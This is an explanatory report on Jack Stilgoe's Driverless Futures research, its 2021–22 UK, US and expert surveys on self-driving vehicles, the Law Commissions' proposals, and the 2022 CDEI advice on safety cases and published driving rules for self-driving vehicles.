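# Jack Stilgoe's Driverless Futures project and his advice on UK self-driving vehicle regulation

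## The Driverless Futures project and the ideas behind it

Driverless Futures? was a British social research project on how society should govern self-driving vehicles, which can drive themselves for at least part of a journey without a person controlling or monitoring them. Its leader, Jack Stilgoe, is a professor of science and technology policy at University College London (UCL) who studies the governance of emerging technologies. He is also on the Responsible AI leadership team of UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, according to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Professor Jack Stilgoe*.

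The UK's Economic and Social Research Council funded the project (grant ES/S001832/1). It ran from 1 January 2019 to 30 June 2022, according to its entry in the UK Data Service archive, *Driverless Futures* (Stilgoe, 2025), which lists three other grant holders, Graham Parkhurst, Peter Jones and Alan Winfield. The original plan, according to UWE Bristol's *Driverless Futures?* page, was for UCL and UWE Bristol to collaborate until December 2021. Sally Stares and Sandra Vucevic, of the sociology department at City, University of London, worked on the surveys.

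The project proposal opened with the death of Joshua Brown, whose Tesla hit a truck in Florida at 74 miles per hour in May 2016 while in "Autopilot" mode. Stilgoe treated the crash as the first fatal one involving a self-driving car, although Autopilot was a driver-assistance system and Brown was still supposed to be watching the road. The proposal argued that societies usually understand a technology's effects only in hindsight, and that waiting for hindsight with self-driving vehicles would be a mistake, because the car had already locked people into ways of living that proved hard to change. Companies had invested around $80 billion in the technology, but almost no social science had explored what the public thought it could mean for transport, so the project set out to ask them.

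### Responsible innovation

That aim is based on responsible innovation, the view that society should help set a technology's direction during its development, not only deal with its effects afterwards. Stilgoe co-wrote an academic framework for it in 2013.

Responsible innovation means, for example, asking the public and the companies early on whether pedestrians should have to change how they cross the road so that self-driving vehicles can work. Pedestrians are hard to predict, and *The attachments of ‘autonomous’ vehicles* (Tennant and Stilgoe, 2021) quotes a researcher whose job would be much easier "if people could agree to cross at zebra crossings". If a government let the vehicles onto the streets and waited to count the collisions, companies might by then have built their software around orderly pedestrians, and councils might have put up barriers to make pedestrians behave that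 way.

A technology is easy to change early on, when little is known about its effects, but hard to change by the time those effects are clear. In *The politics of autonomous vehicles*, Stilgoe and Mladenović (2022) take this dilemma from the scholar David Collingridge and answer that people can anticipate without predicting. They add that the capacity to anticipate has improved since Collingridge wrote in 1980, especially in transport. They assert this more than they demonstrate it, but the past century of cars provides precedents, including campaigns in the 1920s to discipline pedestrians.

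The crossing example also explains why Stilgoe wants to question people as citizens. Pedestrians who never buy or ride in a self-driving vehicle still have a stake in how it behaves, which a survey of likely customers would miss. In *Rejecting acceptance*, Stilgoe and Cohen (2021) describe the usual approach as a chain in which greater awareness leads to acceptance and then to adoption. They object that it treats people as users and presumes a well-defined technology that the public only needs to be told about. Citizens can ask for a different technology, or for the same one in other places and under other rules.

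Stilgoe and Mladenović ask, from the citizen's point of view, who wins, who loses, who decides and who pays. They criticise the focus on the "trolley problem", the thought experiment about whom a vehicle should hit when it cannot avoid hitting someone. A technology executive told one of them in 2018 that the question for regulation was "do we kill the nun or the baby?" They argue that people who frame the issue this way look for ethics in the rules inside the vehicle's software and overlook the rules that governments impose from outside.

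### The operational design domain

Public discussion of self-driving technology tends to follow a six-level scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. A vehicle at Level 5, the highest level, can drive everywhere in all conditions. A Level 4 vehicle also drives without human help, but only within its operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed the system. The domain may be limited by place, type of road (such as motorways), speed (such as under 60 kilometres per hour) or weather (such as no snow), to use the examples in the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022).

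Stilgoe prefers to start from the domain. In the House of Commons Transport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022), he told MPs that the levels of automation suggest a ladder towards a "mythical level 5" and encourage people to imagine an ordinary car with a computer in the driver's place. He wanted MPs to ask instead, "What are the circumstances in which this thing works?"

A shuttle that follows one route at low speed and a taxi that drives around a whole city can both be Level 4. They differ in their domain. Writing the domain down shows what the vehicle depends on, including lane markings, detailed maps, speed limits and the habits of other road users. It also widens the choice of technologies. Stilgoe suggested to the MPs that the most useful systems might be "the safest and most boring ones", and that some of the greatest benefits might come from shared transport or dedicated infrastructure.

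The levels are still useful because they describe how a person and a machine divide the work of driving. The two Law Commissions drew heavily on SAE's vocabulary, though they did not tie their recommendations to any level. A domain helps the public only if companies disclose it and somebody checks that the vehicle stays inside it. One developer told Tennant and Stilgoe that the company had defined its domains very well but that the details were "a bit proprietary". Conditions also change, and the same few hundred metres of street can have a traffic jam, a parade, roadworks or a crash.

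### What the developers said

Those remarks come from the project's interview study. Between 2019 and 2021 Tennant and Stilgoe drew on about 50 interviews, which averaged an hour each, and promised the interviewees anonymity. Sixteen worked in research and development at self-driving technology companies, eleven were technologists in universities and six came from car companies. The rest were academic researchers, policymakers and other stakeholders. Twenty-seven interviewees were from Europe and 22 from North America. The interviews began with what people expected of the technology, then covered its relationships with users, other road users, infrastructure, policymakers and the public.

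The study's central term is "attachments". Tennant and Stilgoe borrow it from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, for whom attachments are the relationships with people, objects, institutions and infrastructure that define a thing and place obligations on it. They use the term more loosely, for whatever a self-driving vehicle relies on or makes demands of. Some attachments are inside the car, such as its map. A former company employee said the car could stop if a windstorm knocked askew a traffic light that the map led it to expect. Other attachments are on the road, such as the white lines on which developers train their software. Others are far from any road, such as the team of 100 people in India who, according to a mapping specialist, labelled the data from laser sensors.

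The main finding is that developers publicly promised a vehicle intelligent enough to drive anywhere without changes to the world around it, but when prompted in interviews, they recognised that such vehicles would depend on many things. They also disagreed about how to handle these dependencies.

Some hoped to overcome the dependencies with more data and computing power, an approach its critics called "brute force". One such developer insisted that "Pedestrians don't need to do anything different". Others proposed to "solve the world one place at a time" by mapping an area in detail and keeping the vehicles within it. Waymo, Google's sister company, was doing this in early 2021 across about 50 square miles around Chandler, Arizona. When the head of one start-up chose to work only on freeways, investors seemed to take it as an admission that the engineers were not good enough. A third group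 wanted to simplify the surroundings with smarter infrastructure, segregated cycle lanes or protected crossings. One academic would have banned pedestrians from wherever the vehicles run.

The developers had no agreed answer to the question about crossing the road. Tennant and Stilgoe conclude that where self-driving vehicles will arrive is a more important question than when. They also warn that if developers and policymakers neglect attachments now, towns and road users may have to adapt later. The interviews support the conclusion well, but the warning is a forecast. The interviews show that some interviewees plainly wanted the world to adapt, without establishing that it will.

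Interviews of this kind have other limits. They can show which arguments exist inside an industry and how people connect them, but 50 interviews without a random sample cannot show how common each view is. The interviewers were looking for dependencies, so finding them is not very surprising, and the details of the answers are better evidence than the agreement among interviewees. Anonymity probably made people more frank, but it also prevents readers from comparing a remark with the speaker's products. The article comments on China, but its regional count covers only Europe and North America. Interviews also cannot settle whether brute force would work, which is an engineering question. Most of the interviews took place while companies were retreating from earlier promises, and the technology has since advanced. Highways News' *A fascinating social experiment* reports that driverless taxis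 are on their way to London.

### From conversations to survey questions

The project could draw on a public dialogue for the views of people outside the industry. The government had commissioned the dialogue through the Department for Transport and Sciencewise, a programme for public discussion of science policy. The consultancy Traverse ran it with UCL researchers, including Stilgoe. The workshops took place between October and December 2018, just before Driverless Futures? began, and the Department for Transport published the results the following October on its page *Public attitudes towards self-driving vehicles* (2019).

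*CAV public acceptability dialogue* (McCool, 2019) reports that 158 people completed at least two of three workshops in Abergavenny, Glasgow, Leeds, Millbrook or Milton Keynes. They questioned specialists and policymakers, compared three imagined futures with the present, and voted at the end of each session. In three of the places, some participants tried a simulator, a self-driving pod or a highly automated car. Their main questions were whether the vehicles would be safe, whether they would be available to all, who would be in control, and how the country would make the transition to roads with self-driving vehicles.

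Most participants were broadly positive, but answering their questions tended to raise new ones. After travelling in a pod at ten miles an hour during the test rides, some people thought a fully automated future was further away than they had assumed. Both results cast doubt on the idea that information leads to acceptance. McCool treats the findings as illustrative of public views, not statistically representative, and notes that the specialists and the materials will have influenced what people thought.

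In *A public consultation on self-driving cars has raised important and challenging questions*, Stilgoe says of the participants that "we treated them as citizens". The consultation's design only partly supports this. The official foreword presents public trust as the way to achieve the technology's full benefits, which is close to the acceptance model that Stilgoe and Cohen criticise. The organisers also gave lower priority to a planned question about the government's own role, to make time for discussing shared vehicles, though participants still raised accountability.

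Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022) explain in *Driverless Futures?* that the project then drew on the interviews and the dialogue to write the questions for its 2021–22 public surveys. Concerns from both reappear in the questionnaire, which has questions on zebra crossings, what should happen after a collision, who stands to gain or lose, and who should make the decisions. This kept the surveys close to real disputes. It also meant that the researchers' reading of those disputes shaped most of what respondents could say, though two open questions let people answer in their own words.

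### The law the project met

While this research was under way, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend legal reforms, were reviewing the rules for self-driving vehicles at the government's request. The review began in 2018, and the Commissions published consultation papers in November 2018, October 2019 and December 2020, according to the Scottish Law Commission's *Automated vehicles* page. They received 404 written responses, held more than 350 meetings and published their joint report on 26 January 2022. An Automated Vehicles Act followed in 2024.

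The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission started from the fact that existing law holds a human driver responsible for what a vehicle does on the road. This makes little sense if the vehicle is driving itself and the person in the driving seat is looking elsewhere. Research on human attention has also found that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to perform it. The commissions therefore proposed a sharp legal distinction between self-driving and driver assistance. A public authority would decide whether a feature could drive safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. If not, the feature would count as driver assistance, and the driver would remain fully responsible.

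Once an authorised feature was switched on, responsibility for the driving would pass to an authorised self-driving entity, the manufacturer or developer that puts the vehicle forward for authorisation. If the vehicle ran a red light, a regulator would take it up with the company, mainly to find out what had happened and prevent it from happening again. Injured people would not have to prove fault, because the insurer would compensate them directly under a 2018 Act.

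The person in the driving seat would become a "user-in-charge", who would not be responsible for the driving while the vehicle drives itself but might have to take over. During that time, users-in-charge would be immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving, but they would keep duties such as arranging insurance. They would have to respond only to a "transition demand", a clear signal to take control that they could see, hear and feel. Without one, they would not have to act on a burst tyre or an approaching ambulance. The demand would have to give them enough time to respond, and reviews of the evidence suggested that ten seconds might be enough. If they failed to respond, the vehicle should at least come to a controlled stop in its lane. A licensed operator would oversee the journeys of vehicles with no user-in-charge.

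These proposals gave the operational design domain legal weight, since a vehicle that met conditions outside its domain would have to recognise this and either issue a transition demand or stop safely. The Commissions assumed that everyone who now has access to the roads, including pedestrians, would keep it, and they proposed no restrictions on existing road users to make way for the vehicles. They left ministers to decide how safe the vehicles should be, calling this "essentially a political question". Those they consulted agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers, but suggested margins ranging from 5% to 75%.

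## What the public and the experts said in the 2021–22 surveys

Over the winter of 2021–22, the project ran separate surveys of the UK public, the US public, and people who worked on self-driving vehicles or followed them closely. Tennant, Stares, Vucevic and Stilgoe wrote up all three, so the findings are their joint work.

The UK survey is the largest. In October and November 2021, 4,860 people completed it online, taking a median of 22 minutes. The survey company Qualtrics recruited them from panels of people who sign up to answer questionnaires, usually for shopping vouchers. The researchers set quotas for age and gender, then weighted the answers because the sample still had too few younger men and too many older ones. They also removed 901 responses, 16% of the original sample, mostly from people who had rushed, typed nonsense or given the same answer to every item in a list. Everyone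 answered a common set of questions and then one of five modules: collisions and road rules; zebra crossings; cyclists and pedestrians; data; and attitudes to robots and AI. Each module had between 839 and 1,010 respondents.

The US survey followed in February and March 2022, with 1,890 people and nearly the same questions. For the expert survey, the researchers emailed their contacts and people those contacts suggested, and posted invitations on two Reddit forums. Eighty people completed the short version, 32 of them from Reddit, and 73 went on to answer every question about the vehicles. Almost 90% were men. Stilgoe and his co-authors admit they use the word "experts" loosely. Only 37 of the 80 were involved in developing the technology, and 35 described themselves as interested observers (people could tick more than one role).

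### Uncomfortable, but in favour of development

In the UK, 58% of respondents said they would be uncomfortable riding in a self-driving vehicle, and 55% said the same about sharing the road with one. About a quarter were comfortable with either. Yet 52% thought the technology should be developed, while 39% thought it should not.

The wording of the questions explains much of this difference. The question of whether "this technology should be developed" was about an unspecified future, so respondents could say yes without giving anything up. The comfort question was about riding in one of the vehicles "instead of the existing ways you travel", which many people probably took to mean giving up their car or bus now. Other surveys show the same pattern. In the module on AI, 16% of respondents said they would be uncomfortable in a vehicle controlled by AI but also expected AI to drive better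 than people one day.

People who were undecided about comfort could choose "neither comfortable nor uncomfortable", but the development question had no middle option, so undecided people had to lean one way or say they were not sure. Much of the support for development was tentative, with 30% answering "maybe yes" and 22% "definitely yes".

Answers to the two open questions also varied with the wording. Before defining self-driving vehicles, the researchers asked people what the term first brought to mind, and classed 55% of the answers as negative and 15% as positive. When they later asked why the technology should or should not be developed, 36% of the answers were positive, as more people mentioned uses such as helping older or disabled people to travel. Two of the researchers sorted the answers by hand. On two batches of 25 respondents that both coded, their agreement was 0.66 and then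 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement.

Only 28% of respondents were negative on all these five measures, and 8% were positive on all five. A headline such as "most people reject self-driving vehicles" or "most people support them" therefore depends on which question the writer picks.

Tennant, Stilgoe and colleagues later analysed the written answers from both countries in a peer-reviewed paper, *Public anticipations of self-driving vehicles in the UK and US* (2025). They found that people wrote most about safety, more often as a worry than as a hope. They also argue that members of the public may not share the assumptions behind developers' vision of the future.

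### Who gains, who decides and how safe is safe enough

More than 70% of UK respondents expected the companies developing the vehicles to benefit the most, while only 13% thought poorer people would benefit more than richer people. Views on access were less one-sided, with 43% agreeing that the vehicles would widen access to travel and 39% thinking people outside urban areas would lose out.

People's views also depended on the type of vehicle. On a sliding scale of usefulness to society, 62% placed low-speed shuttle buses on the useful side, compared with 42% for privately owned cars and 33% for lorries. One respondent wrote, "For public sector vehicles yes, for private no." This fits the case for shared transport that Stilgoe put to MPs. But people who wanted the technology developed tended to rate every type of vehicle as more useful (a correlation of 0.78).

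Most respondents wanted regulation, with 81% agreeing that there should be international standards and 73% agreeing that national governments should regulate the vehicles. But 57% had little or no confidence in national governments to make the decisions. These answers are compatible, since someone can believe that governments should regulate the vehicles and still expect them to do it badly.

The answers about companies are hard to reconcile. Around half of respondents (51%) had medium or high confidence in the developers as decision-makers, but 40% said they did not trust them to make sure the vehicles were safe, and 25% disagreed with that statement. Fewer respondents (26%) had confidence in the public as a decision-maker, although two-thirds wanted the vehicles introduced only with the support of a clear majority of the public. They may have wanted the public to be able to veto the vehicles'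 introduction but not to write the rules.

On safety, 61% set what the researchers call a high bar, saying that self-driving vehicles should be much safer than the safest human driver or should never cause a serious collision. About another fifth wanted them to be at least as safe as the safest human driver. The remaining 18% chose the more lenient answers, "as safe as an average human driver" or "it doesn't matter". Yet 76% of this group were uncomfortable with riding in one of the vehicles, and many had written hostile comments. The researchers suspect that these people did not want the technology at all and so did not engage with the question.

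People with the most positive views were more likely than others to set a high safety standard. They may have believed the technology could meet it. The experts set a lower standard on average, perhaps because they worried that a very high one would delay deployment. Parliament later chose a different standard, the careful and competent driver. The survey did not offer that option, so it cannot show whether the public would accept it.

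### Where the experts disagreed

The experts were far more comfortable with the technology than the public, and they wanted fewer constraints on how the vehicles behave.

| Share of respondents who agreed | UK public | US public | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfortable riding in a self-driving vehicle | 24% | 28% | 68% |
| It must be clear when a vehicle is driving itself | 86% | 79% | 46% |
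| The vehicles should stick to the formal rules of the road in all situations | 80% | 67% | 36% |
| They should be allowed to break the formal rules in some situations | 17% | 28% | 57% |
| They should only be introduced with the support of a clear public majority | 66% | 60% | 12% (developers only) |
| Companies must always be able to explain their vehicles' actions | 91% | 89% | 75% |

The published reports give conflicting figures for majority support. The UK report gives 66% throughout, but the expert report gives 76% for the same UK question. For the US, the expert report gives 70%, while the US report by Stilgoe and his co-authors gives 60%. The lower figures are safer to use because they come from the reports devoted to those surveys. The experts' 12% also needs care because it covers only the "technological experts", a group of at most 37 people, so it represents about four individuals.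 Another 69% of that group disagreed with the statement.

The figures on labelling, which means marking a vehicle on the outside so that other road users can tell it is driving itself, conflict more seriously. The summaries of the UK and US reports say the experts' "most striking position" is that 61% of them reject the idea that it must be clear when a vehicle is driving itself, but they also say that 46% agree with it. The two figures add up to more than 100%, and the detailed results in the expert report support the 46%. The experts were therefore divided on labelling, and the claim that most of them rejected it should be dropped. The expert report also contains a smaller slip on the formal rules. Its commentary puts UK public support for strict compliance at 70%, but its own summary and the UK report both put it at 80%.

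Even with the corrected figures, the public and the experts gave very different answers. They may have differed on labelling partly because the statement mentioned no drawback. Clear majorities of the experts expected pedestrians to step in front of cautious self-driving vehicles and drivers to cut in front of them, and a label would let people identify those vehicles. Members of the public had less reason to think of this drawback when answering.

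The public held self-driving vehicles to a stricter standard on road rules than human drivers. Most (77%) agreed that human drivers sometimes have to use common sense instead of just following the Highway Code, and 42% agreed that they sometimes need to break the rules. But 60% thought self-driving vehicles would be limited by their lack of common sense, which would be a good reason not to trust them to decide when a rule no longer applies. The experts were more willing to allow exceptions, but the survey cannot show whether they thought strict compliance would be impractical or wanted the vehicles to drive more like people.

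The experts did support some constraints, however. About 77% of them disagreed that technology companies should regulate the vehicles, compared with 30% of the UK public. At least 70% of the experts said that pedestrians should not have to change how they cross the road to help self-driving vehicles, and most of the UK public agreed.

Expertise may not be the main reason the experts and the public answered differently. The expert group was overwhelmingly male and keen on technology, and its general attitudes were close to those of the most technologically optimistic tenth of men in the two public samples.

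### How far to trust the numbers

Sampling error is the easiest source of uncertainty to calculate. For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a proportion *p* give some answer, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is widest when *p* is 50%. At that value, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for the full UK sample of 4,860, 3.1 points for a module of about 970 people, 11 points for the 80 experts and 16 points for the 37 developers.

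By this measure, the main differences between the public and the experts are reliable. If the experts were a random sample, the true share in favour of labelling would probably be between 35% and 57%, still far below the public's 86%. Smaller differences among the experts mean little. For example, 42% thought the vehicles would struggle with pedestrians crossing the road and 36% thought they would cope well, but replacing a few of the volunteers could have reversed that order.

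But none of these samples was random, so the formula does not account for the larger problem of who took part. The researchers balanced the UK sample for age and gender and checked it against the population for region and income. They could not balance it for attitudes to technology, which were much more closely related to people's answers. When asked whether self-driving vehicles should be developed, 80% of the least technologically optimistic fifth of respondents gave negative reasons, compared with 13% of the most optimistic fifth.

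Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of adults would never join an online panel, and that 78% of them would be uncomfortable riding in a self-driving vehicle, compared with the 58% found in the survey. The figure for all adults would then be 62%. That four-point error is almost three times the sampling margin, and surveying more panel members would not reduce it. People who answer online questionnaires for vouchers are probably more at ease with technology than those who do not. If so, the survey understates public discomfort, but nobody has measured this.

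Selection bias is a worse problem in the expert survey, because there is no list of experts to check the sample against. People who know the researchers may share some of their interests, and people who discuss self-driving vehicles on Reddit are likely to be enthusiasts. The survey is good evidence that informed people disagree with the public about labelling and road rules, but poor evidence of what percentage of the industry does.

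### Would more information help?

Stilgoe and his co-authors conclude that greater awareness will not resolve public distrust, although companies often suggest it will. They argue that the public's doubts reflect real uncertainties, since the experts were also split on questions such as whether vehicles with fast reactions should be allowed to drive closer together. More information cannot settle questions on which experts disagree, or the questions of who should benefit and who should make the rules.

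The argument is reasonable, but the surveys did not test it. Each person answered once, not before and after receiving information. One pattern in the UK data even seems to favour the companies' view. The researchers scored people from 0 to 7 on how much they had heard about, talked about and searched for information on self-driving vehicles. Among those who scored 7, 12% had a negative first reaction, compared with 57% of those who scored 0.

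That does not show that information changed anyone's mind, because people who already like a technology are more likely to read about it. The pattern is also uneven. People who scored 1, typically because they had heard a little about the technology but never discussed it, were the most negative, at 64%. Living near the vehicles also seemed to make little difference. The US survey included 152 residents of Maricopa County, Arizona, where companies had been running self-driving vehicles around Phoenix for several years. They were slightly more positive than other Americans in the survey but slightly less positive than people from the south-western states in general. Only three of the 152 had ridden in a self-driving vehicle.

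Project Endeavour, a government-funded trial, offers more direct evidence of how a ride affects opinion. In August 2021, people in Greenwich, south-east London, booked a slot online, watched a safety demonstration and rode for about 20 minutes in a self-driving Ford Mondeo. Two trained staff supervised the car and answered questions. DG Cities, the consultancy that ran the public research, reports in *Creating Safe Self-driving Services* that the share of participants who agreed that such vehicles would be safer than human-driven ones rose from 68.3% before the trial to 83.6% afterwards. In its national survey of 2,491 people, 29.9% agreed and 44.2% disagreed. Houghton, in *Is the public ready for self-driving cars?*, suggests that trials, education or more information could win over the undecided quarter.

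The participants were not typical of that quarter. Before the ride, they were more than twice as likely as people in the national survey to think the vehicles would be safer. DG Cities acknowledges that the trial probably attracted people who were interested in the technology and willing to give up time for it. A ride may do less to reassure people who would never book one than it does to reassure enthusiasts.

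The rise is also uncertain. DG Cities reports 109 usable surveys from before the trial, although its percentages fit a total of 139 better, and only 55 from after it. With so few responses, the margin of error on the 15-point rise is about 13 points. Some or all of the rise could also have occurred because people who enjoyed the ride were more likely to fill in the second survey. By contrast, the share who strongly agreed that they would feel safe using a self-driving vehicle tomorrow fell from 35.3% to 16.4%, although overall agreement rose from 51.8% to 61.9%. One participant thought the technology was "three quarters of the way there".

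Several participants also said they trusted the car partly because a safety driver could take over, so the trial cannot show how they would feel without one. *Understanding safety perceptions, trust, and acceptance of autonomous shuttles* (2026), which draws on a UK survey conducted before a shuttle trial, recommends clear human oversight in early services.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Endeavour provides weak evidence that a supervised ride can make people think the vehicles are safer. Stilgoe and his co-authors are also concerned with labelling, explanations after a crash and who profits, which a smooth ride around Greenwich does not address. A better test would invite people at random, compare each person's answers before and after a ride, and ask about rules and decision-making as well as safety. Without such a test, the claim that information will not resolve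 distrust is plausible but not yet established.

### Polling since the surveys

Attitudes had changed little in the years before the project. Some of the same researchers had been asking British people similar questions since 2015. Comfort rose slightly between 2016 and 2018, then fell back by 2021. In *Public discomfort at the prospect of autonomous vehicles*, Tennant, Stares and Howard (2019) also found that earlier surveys typically showed discomfort.

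More recent polls had similar results. In September 2025, 54% of more than 1,000 UK drivers said they would not use a fully self-driving car (Huseyin, 2025, *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows*). In February 2026, *Britons avoid driverless cars despite major brands launching trials across London soon* (Visavadia, 2026) reported that nearly three in five motorists would be uncomfortable travelling in one. That is very close to the 58% in 2021, but the earlier survey included non-drivers, so the similarity may be partly coincidence.

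London is a useful test because companies have been preparing to launch driverless taxis there. YouGov polled Londoners in June 2026 for the Greater London Authority's *Autonomous passenger vehicles, June 2026* (2026). Only 29% supported introducing the vehicles in the city, while 42% opposed it. Their most common concern, at 48%, was how the vehicles would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies. One might have expected more support, because people who lived in or near city centres were the most positive group in the 2021 UK survey. But the London poll was about taxis, which more people had rated as not useful than useful in 2021, and about people's own streets.

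Wording also makes it hard to compare the American results. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 71% of US adults would be not too or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car (*5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, 2026). The project's US figure in 2022 was 53%, but its question, unlike Pew's, had a neutral option. In Pew's poll, 23% were at least somewhat comfortable, compared with 28% in 2022.

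None of these polls repeats the 2021 questions with a comparable sample, so they cannot establish a trend, but their results make it unlikely that opinion has shifted much in favour of the vehicles. Demand for regulation has also persisted. Highways News' *Britons ‘cautious but curious’ about driverless taxis* (2026) describes a March 2026 survey of 1,540 people in Great Britain, in which a clear majority wanted the government and regulators to act before companies could expand their driverless taxi services.

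## The 2022 government advisory report on responsible innovation in self-driving vehicles

Some of the project's findings reached the government through *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles*, a report by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that advised on the use of data and AI. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a policy unit shared by the transport and business departments, commissioned the report to guide future regulation. CDEI published the report, which made 46 recommendations, on 19 August 2022, about seven months after the Law Commissions' proposals.

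CDEI interviewed 32 experts from industry, universities and the public sector. It also consulted the Law Commissions, the data protection regulator and the agencies responsible for vehicle approval and driving tests. Stilgoe contributed his expertise, as did John McDermid, a professor of software engineering at the University of York.

The report appeared under CDEI's name, and its acknowledgements do not link either professor to a particular recommendation. Stilgoe told the House of Commons Transport Committee three months later that he was "one of the authors", so he shares the credit, but no single proposal can safely be attributed to him. The introduction's claim that public trust "will drive adoption and innovation" fits poorly with his other work, because it is close to the chain from awareness to adoption that he and Cohen had criticised the year before.

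CDEI wanted its advice to complement the Law Commissions' scheme without duplicating it. The Commissions had proposed who should be responsible for a vehicle's driving, and CDEI set out what the responsible companies should have to prove, publish and report. Fourteen of the recommendations concern road safety and ten concern public trust. The others cover privacy, fairness, explainability, data sharing and governance. Most are addressed to regulators or to the company acting as the authorised self-driving entity.

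The report and its 46 recommendations left out jobs, land use, taxation, regional inequality and the climate, which CDEI called important but outside its scope. This made the advice narrower than the research behind it, which also covered who would gain or lose from the technology.

### Why there is no number for "safe enough"

CDEI declined to say how much safer than human drivers the vehicles should be, because it thought no evidence could settle the question. One difficulty is that average safety can improve while some road users face more risk. Suppose crashes in a city kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and that with self-driving vehicles they would kill 20 occupants and 50 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 30%, but pedestrians would be worse off. CDEI cites research showing a similar shift on US roads, which since 2000 have, on average, become safer for drivers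 and more dangerous for pedestrians.

People may also demand far more safety from a machine than from a human driver. Studies of risk perception have found that people are especially alarmed by risks that seem new, artificial, catastrophic or beyond their control. CDEI suggests that if the public comes to see self-driving vehicles as it sees trains and aircraft, it could expect them to be 100 times safer than human-driven ones. That figure comes from a 2019 study that CDEI describes in a footnote as a small survey, so it shows that the gap could be large but doesn't reliably measure it.

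Even if everyone agreed on a safety target, a regulator could not check that the vehicles met it before they were on the road. CDEI cites Stilgoe on this point. Suppose human drivers cause one death every 200 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its system does no worse, a company would have to drive about 600 million miles (three divided by the death rate per mile) without causing a death, and by then the vehicles would already be widespread.

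These are good reasons for not fixing a number in advance, but whoever authorises a vehicle must still judge whether its evidence is good enough. Without a stated threshold, outsiders will find it harder to tell how strict that judgement was. CDEI said that a tolerable level of risk would become clearer as the government introduced the vehicles gradually.

### The safety case

CDEI proposed safety cases instead of a number. In a safety case, a company makes a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Safety cases are already common in the car industry. CDEI wanted engineers to gather the evidence while they designed the vehicle, because a safety check at the end comes too late to change much.

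The engineers would identify the hazards the software could contribute to and set requirements to address them. They would carry those requirements through to the detailed design and show that the finished software met them. Because nobody can foresee every hazard, they would also look for dangerous behaviour that the requirements had missed. The more the software contributed to the risk, the stronger their evidence would have to be.

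The case would hold only for the vehicle's operational design domain. If an operator wanted to run a shuttle on a route with a level crossing, for example, the domain would have to include level crossings. The company would have to check this before the service began.

A full safety case is very long, so the company would send the regulator a report summarising it. The regulator would read this alongside independent audits of how the company manages safety and, once the vehicles were in use, records of incidents. A software update would require a revised report if, for example, it extended what the system could do or shifted risk from one group of road users to another, but not if it only made the vehicle's path more energy-efficient.

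CDEI also went further than the Law Commissions on handovers. The company would stay responsible for the driving until the user-in-charge was confirmed to have taken control. If nobody responded on a motorway, the vehicle might move to the left-hand lane, keep pace with the traffic and stop at the next emergency refuge area.

Any safety case has a weakness, because the company that writes it knows far more about the vehicle than the regulator does. CDEI recognised this danger, citing the crashes of Boeing's 737 Max aircraft as evidence that a close relationship between regulators and industry can lead to complacency and serious harm. Independent audits would help, as would the plain-language summary of the safety case that CDEI wanted companies to publish, though outsiders could challenge a safety case more effectively with the full evidence than with a summary.

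### The Safe and Ethical Operational Concept

Road rules leave a lot to the driver's judgement. Several rules in the Highway Code tell drivers to do something "when it is safe to do so", and software needs a more definite instruction. CDEI therefore proposed that each company write a Safe and Ethical Operational Concept (SEOC), a public statement of the constraints on a vehicle's behaviour and of which constraint wins when two conflict. An annex gives eight sample constraints, in substance:

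1. Do not collide with anything.
2. Keep a safe distance from other objects, allowing for where they are likely to move.
3. Stay on the road, except at an access point such as a driveway.
4. Avoid movements that could hurt passengers or make them uncomfortable.
5. Leave the road elsewhere if that reduces the overall risk.
6. Do not force other vehicles to break any of these constraints.
7. Do not make people worry about their safety.
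8. Follow directions from authorised persons.

Suppose a police officer, who would presumably count as an authorised person, waves a self-driving taxi past the scene of a crash. If a paramedic has just stepped in front of the taxi, it stays where it is, because avoiding a collision takes priority over following the officer's direction. If the only problem is that the taxi would pass closer than usual to a parked ambulance or worry bystanders, it follows the direction and goes ahead.

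But if the officer waves the taxi onto a grass verge, staying on the road takes priority over obeying the officer. Another of the sample rules allows the vehicle to leave the road if this reduces the overall risk and avoids a collision. The taxi could therefore drive onto the verge to avoid a crash, but not just to obey the officer, as a human driver normally would.

Publishing the rules would let outsiders find problems like this one. A police force could object to the rule about verges before anyone was hurt. A cycling group could check whether a company allowed its vehicles to pass cyclists closely to save time. After a collision, investigators could compare what the vehicle did with what the company had said it would do. Publishing the rules would not show that the software followed them, so CDEI also wanted companies to give regulators evidence that it did and to monitor the vehicles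 for breaches.

The report is unclear about how much of the SEOC the public would see. One recommendation is that the SEOC itself be public, while another is that the company publish a summary. A summary could easily leave out the order of priority, which is the most informative part.

The sample is also incomplete, as CDEI acknowledges by calling it illustrative. A child and a bollard both count simply as objects to avoid, and no rule covers which to hit if the vehicle cannot avoid both. CDEI expected a full version to cover unavoidable emergencies and the priority of vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. CDEI also thought companies would probably have to report occasions when one constraint overrode another. But every emergency stop puts avoiding a collision above passengers' comfort, so regulators would need some way to filter the reports.

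The SEOC would combine the rules inside a vehicle's software with the outside regulation that Stilgoe and Mladenović thought people neglected. The company would write the rules, following official guidance on how road rules apply to self-driving vehicles, and the regulator would examine them before authorising the vehicle. CDEI also rejected the argument that self-driving vehicles should be exempt from existing road rules because they would be safer.

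### Explanations and shared data

After the 2016 Tesla crash in Florida, US investigators could tell that the car had failed to detect the truck, but one of them said the data "was not sufficient to let us know why" (*We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, Issues in Science and Technology). If the data were also insufficient after a self-driving vehicle crashed, the regulator might be unable to judge whether the company had been careless or whether the same failure would happen again.

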